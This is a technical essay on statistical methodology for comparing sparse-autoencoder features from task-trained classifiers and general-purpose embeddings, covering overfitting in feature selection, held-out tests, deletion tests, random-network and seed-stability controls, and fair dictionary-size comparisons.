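In a large dictionary, some features will correlate with the outcome by chance. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 texts and a dictionary of independent features unrelated to the outcome, and keeps the 20 features with the strongest correlations. A regression on those 20 will explain none of the variation in the outcome on new texts, but on the original texts it will seem to explain about 7% if the dictionary has 1,000 features and about 11% if it has 16,000.

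The test texts can't be the ones the researcher used to select features. With task-trained representations, they also have to be left out of the classifier's training data, because a classifier can memorise labels.

Even on new texts, running more tests requires a lower significance threshold, as it did for Carlson's 10,000 features. Dividing 0.05 by 20 hypotheses gives a threshold of 0.0025. But a researcher who tries two models with five dictionaries each, and reports only the best set of 20 hypotheses, has run 200 tests, so the threshold should be 0.00025.

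Picking the best of several methods can also inflate results, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a way to avoid this. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the original vectors of the language model Gemma-2-9B, and others on 16 or 128 SAE features. They picked the classifier with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. An SAE classifier had the best validation AUC in 14 tasks, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUC. Including them also didn't help when training data was scarce or unbalanced.

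Peng and colleagues reply that detecting a known concept differs from finding an unknown one. They also note that a reconstruction contains less information than the original vector, so SAE classifiers start at a disadvantage. An SAE can therefore be useful for discovery even if its features predict less well than the original vectors, but the size of the gap is worth reporting for both routes. Suppose a click classifier's vectors give an AUC of 0.80 and the features selected from them give 0.70, while embeddings give 0.74 and their features give 0.72. The embedding features predict better, even though the classifier's vectors contain more predictive information, because the classifier's dictionary or the selection step lost some of that information.

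How a test combines tokens can also determine which classifier wins. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token of each text, SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones 2.2% of the time. When the SAE classifiers could use each feature's highest activation on any token, they won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary classifiers could also use all the tokens. Comparing token-level features from a classifier with features from a ready-made text embedding could easily go wrong in the same way.

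Finally, the labels may be wrong. One of the 113 tasks uses CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single feature for ungrammatical text had an AUC of only 0.76, but many of the sentences it appeared to misclassify did look ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the CoLA label on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On those sentences, the single feature matched the majority vote more often than a logistic regression on the original vectors did. A classifier fine-tuned on such labels can learn their systematic errors, which will raise its score on held-out data with the same errors.

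### Deleting a feature inside the model

With $e$ for the reconstruction error, a model's vector is exactly

$$h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j + e.$$

The researcher deletes feature $i$ by replacing $h$ with $h - z_i d_i$, then runs the rest of the model and records how much the output changes. The error $e$ is left in place so that nothing else in the vector changes. As a control, the researcher should also delete random features that are active about as often and as strongly as feature $i$, since removing any large part of a vector is likely to affect the output.

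If deleting a feature barely changes the output, the model may still use the information that feature carries. Suppose two features both respond to food poisoning, and a classifier's output depends on whichever is more active. When they are equally active, deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, but deleting both changes it a lot.

If deleting a feature changes the classifier's output a lot, the classifier uses that feature, but the feature may not cause the outcome. For example, if long headlines in the training data happened to be about popular topics, a click classifier might rely on length even though readers don't care about it. The length feature would then pass the deletion test, while a real cause that the classifier had failed to learn would not.

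The deletion test is also hard to apply to the embedding route, because only the final regression predicts clicks, and it is built to use the selected features. A comparison that counted successful deletions inside the model as evidence of relevance would automatically favor the task-trained route.

A fairer version tests the descriptions. The researcher edits texts to add or remove what each description mentions, much as Dugan and colleagues did to check their detectors' explanations, and then runs a separate classifier on the edited texts. Researchers can apply this test to descriptions from both routes, but it still only shows what that classifier responds to.

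### Data from a new source

Hypotheses found in Upworthy's headlines need a test on another publisher's headlines.

Kantamneni and colleagues altered the texts in eight of their tasks, such as by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE classifiers often performed worse on the altered texts than logistic regression on the original vectors. To test whether spurious features were the cause, they had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Using only the top feature raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the loss caused by altering the texts, so spurious features were not the main problem. Some features with sensible descriptions stopped working on the altered texts. For example, the feature for "living room" did not activate on the French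 translation.

The description of that feature, "mentions of living rooms", is still correct in French, and a language model could use it to find the right texts. The feature and its description therefore need separate tests on the new source. If only the description passes, a social scientist still has a good hypothesis, but a detector that uses the feature's activations will fail.

Researchers also have to avoid using the new source in any earlier decision. A researcher who tries ten dictionaries on another publisher's headlines and keeps the best has used those headlines as validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by using one SAE for all the altered tasks.

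### Expert judgement and new experiments

Experts can judge whether a hypothesis is informative, which no accuracy score measures. They should see the descriptions from both routes in random order, without knowing which route produced each one. It would help if they rated separately whether a hypothesis is new to them and whether it merely restates the outcome. "Expresses disappointment" might do well on other scales but should be rated as a restatement. However, ratings don't show that a hypothesis is true, and experts may prefer hypotheses that fit what they already believe.

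A new experiment can test whether a hypothesis is true. For example, to test whether questions reduce clicks, a publisher could write two versions of each headline, one with a question and one without, and randomly assign each viewer to see one of them. The versions should otherwise be as similar as possible, including in length and vagueness.

Such experiments need many viewers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ in a click rate $p$ at the 5% level, each version needs about

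$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

viewers. If 2% of viewers click and a question lowers this by 0.2 percentage points, that is about 78,000 viewers per version. Correcting for 20 hypotheses would nearly double the number. Experiments are therefore most practical for the few hypotheses that have survived the cheaper tests.

### Controls with random networks and random directions

A feature can be easy to describe even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing those parameters with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of the features were about as accurate as they were for the trained models.

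The likely reason is that a random network still preserves some of its input's structure. For example, it can give the word "refund" a recognisable vector wherever the word appears, and an SAE can then learn a feature for it. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the accuracy of the descriptions fell to near chance.

Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. Description fidelity doesn't capture this difference.

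Someone auditing a classifier can't treat a feature as evidence of what the classifier has learned if the feature also appears in a random network. Stricter controls are the same model before fine-tuning and a copy fine-tuned on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label copy can't have learned anything real about the outcome. Someone studying readers may still find a feature useful if it comes from the text alone, since a single word can affect clicks. But word counts would probably have revealed that feature too, so they should be among the baselines.

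Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the stricter versions, either the decoder's directions or the encoder's stayed completely fixed. Explained variance and editing are for different types of SAE:

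| | Fully trained | Kept near random start | Fixed decoder | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | about 0.72 | about 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

SAEs kept close to their random initialization scored almost as well as fully trained ones on description accuracy (0.87 vs. 0.90) and on detecting known concepts with a single feature (0.69 vs. 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual metrics don't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

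That conclusion is reasonable, but an SAE can learn a good deal while its directions stay "near random". A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to some other, useful direction, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the model used here typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The completely fixed versions are better controls, and they do clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, but not always at detecting known concepts. In one setting, the version with the fixed decoder scored 0.70 on that task, the same as the fully trained SAE. A high score there is therefore especially weak evidence for either route.

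### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and paired up the features of the resulting SAEs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

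Features that appeared in only one SAE could still be easy to describe. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An accurately described hypothesis could therefore depend on chance in a single training run.

A task-trained dictionary and a general-purpose one that share only 40% of their features may differ no more than two dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds. Measuring how much disagreement is normal requires training dictionaries with several seeds on each model. Features from different models must also be matched by their activations on the same texts, because their directions belong to different spaces.

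Starting from a public dictionary can hide how much the features depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement among them may partly reflect this. Dictionaries fine-tuned from the same Gemma Scope SAE aren't independent replications either.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to whether a researcher should discard features that don't reappear when an SAE is trained again. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared in either nearly all the other runs or almost none. Deleting the unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, hardly affected reconstruction or GPT-2's next-word predictions. This held even when they deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate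 for unstable features being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features were also more often about fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

But predicting the next word differs from predicting clicks or ratings. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and one of them could represent a rare but important complaint. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of the vector space, which each run divides differently. It therefore seems better to check whether a hypothesis reappears across runs than whether a particular feature does. For example, if most runs lead to a hypothesis about food poisoning, it matters little that they reach it through different features.

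The amount of training data also affects stability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the large run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to that of the large run with much less data, and feature descriptions didn't become consistently more accurate as data increased. Both measures might therefore suggest that a dictionary needs no more data when its features would still change substantially with further training.

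### Do sparse features agree across models?

If different models led to the same features, the choice of representation would matter less. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, looked for such agreement in 30 representations of photographs and their captions, taken from language models, text and image embedding models, and models trained on both. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each representation. For every item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each representation and measured how many of them two representations shared.

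The overlap was usually larger for SAE activations than for the original vectors, most clearly between image models and text models. Between models of the same kind of data, the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed. Bangachev and colleagues also paired features one to one and found that the activations of paired features were correlated far more strongly than expected by chance.

They explain this with a model in which the vector for an input $X$ is

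$$h = A\,(s \odot m) + \eta.$$

The list $s$ uses zeros and ones to record which attributes the input has, and $m$ lists the strength of each attribute. The columns of $A$ are the attributes' directions, $\eta$ is noise, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Because $s$ depends only on the input, it is the same for every model. The strengths and directions depend on how the model was built and trained.

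If this also held for task-trained models, fine-tuning would change how strongly a model represents each attribute but not which attributes it represents. A general-purpose dictionary could then find every attribute a task-trained one could, if it were large enough to include the weak ones. But the model is based on the assumption that every attribute an input has is represented with at least some minimum strength. Neural collapse violates this assumption, because the difference between the representations of food poisoning and dishonest billing can shrink to zero.

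The experiment also didn't include models fine-tuned on an outcome such as clicks. Two models can represent the same photographs as similar because both represent the main objects, and still differ on a detail that affects clicks. Agreement between models isn't evidence that a feature is relevant either, since two models may both represent the double colons in GPT-4o's peer reviews because both were given the same reviews. Finding a feature by both routes makes it less likely to be an artefact of one model, but it could still be an artefact of the data.

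### A fair comparison

The cleanest comparison uses one model before and after fine-tuning, with vectors from the same layer and the same rule for combining tokens. Comparing a fine-tuned BERT with a commercial embedding model would also change the model's size, design and pretraining data. Both versions should have new SAEs trained on the same texts, ideally ones the classifier did not see during fine-tuning. The dictionaries should be the same size, and the selection step should pick the same number of features from each. The same language model should describe the selected features, using the same instructions and number of examples.

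Sparsity is harder to equalise. In the last layer that Dugan and colleagues used, the fine-tuned model's dictionary had far fewer active features than the pretrained model's, so forcing both dictionaries to use the same number could handicap one of them. It is fairer to try the same short list of sparsity settings for each model and use validation texts to choose the best setting for each.

Unequal dictionary sizes can make one model wrongly appear better than another, even on held-out data. Suppose two models represent four independent properties of restaurant reviews identically, giving each property a scale of 1 and a direction perpendicular to the others. Décor and parking don't affect ratings. Slow service lowers a rating by one star and food poisoning by two, and the total variance of the ratings is 1.

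| Property | Share of reviews | Cost of omitting it from the dictionary | Share of rating variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Décor | 30% | 0.21 | 0% |
| Parking | 20% | 0.16 | 0% |
| Slow service | 10% | 0.09 | 9% |
| Food poisoning | 5% | 0.0475 | 19% |

An SAE with three features leaves out food poisoning because omitting it adds the least to its loss. If the researcher gives the classifier's SAE three features and the embedding model's SAE four, the classifier's features will explain 9% of the variation in ratings and the embeddings' features 28%. If the researcher compares only the best feature from each, the embeddings' feature still explains more, 19% against 9%. Swapping the dictionary sizes would reverse the result, although the vectors are identical. A correction for multiple tests wouldn't help, because food poisoning really does predict ratings.

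Real dictionaries seem to behave similarly. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that larger dictionaries keep the most common features and add rarer ones. In their tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. The comparison is therefore worth repeating at several dictionary sizes. If the task-trained model does better with small dictionaries but not with large ones, fine-tuning has probably made the relevant properties easier to find without adding new ones.

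The directions a dictionary learns also depend on its training texts. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries for the same embedding model on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. Using an in-domain dictionary for one model and a general dictionary for the other could therefore produce similar differences even if the models were identical.

Each version of the comparison needs several seeds, for both the fine-tuning and the SAEs. Suppose five runs on the task-trained model give 14, 9, 12, 15 and 10 significant hypotheses, and five on the general-purpose model give 11, 13, 8, 12 and 11. The averages are 12 and 11, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.4, so these runs don't show which model is better. A researcher with only one run of each might have seen 15 against 8, or 9 against 13. The same runs should also be tested on a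 new source, where the ranking may be different.
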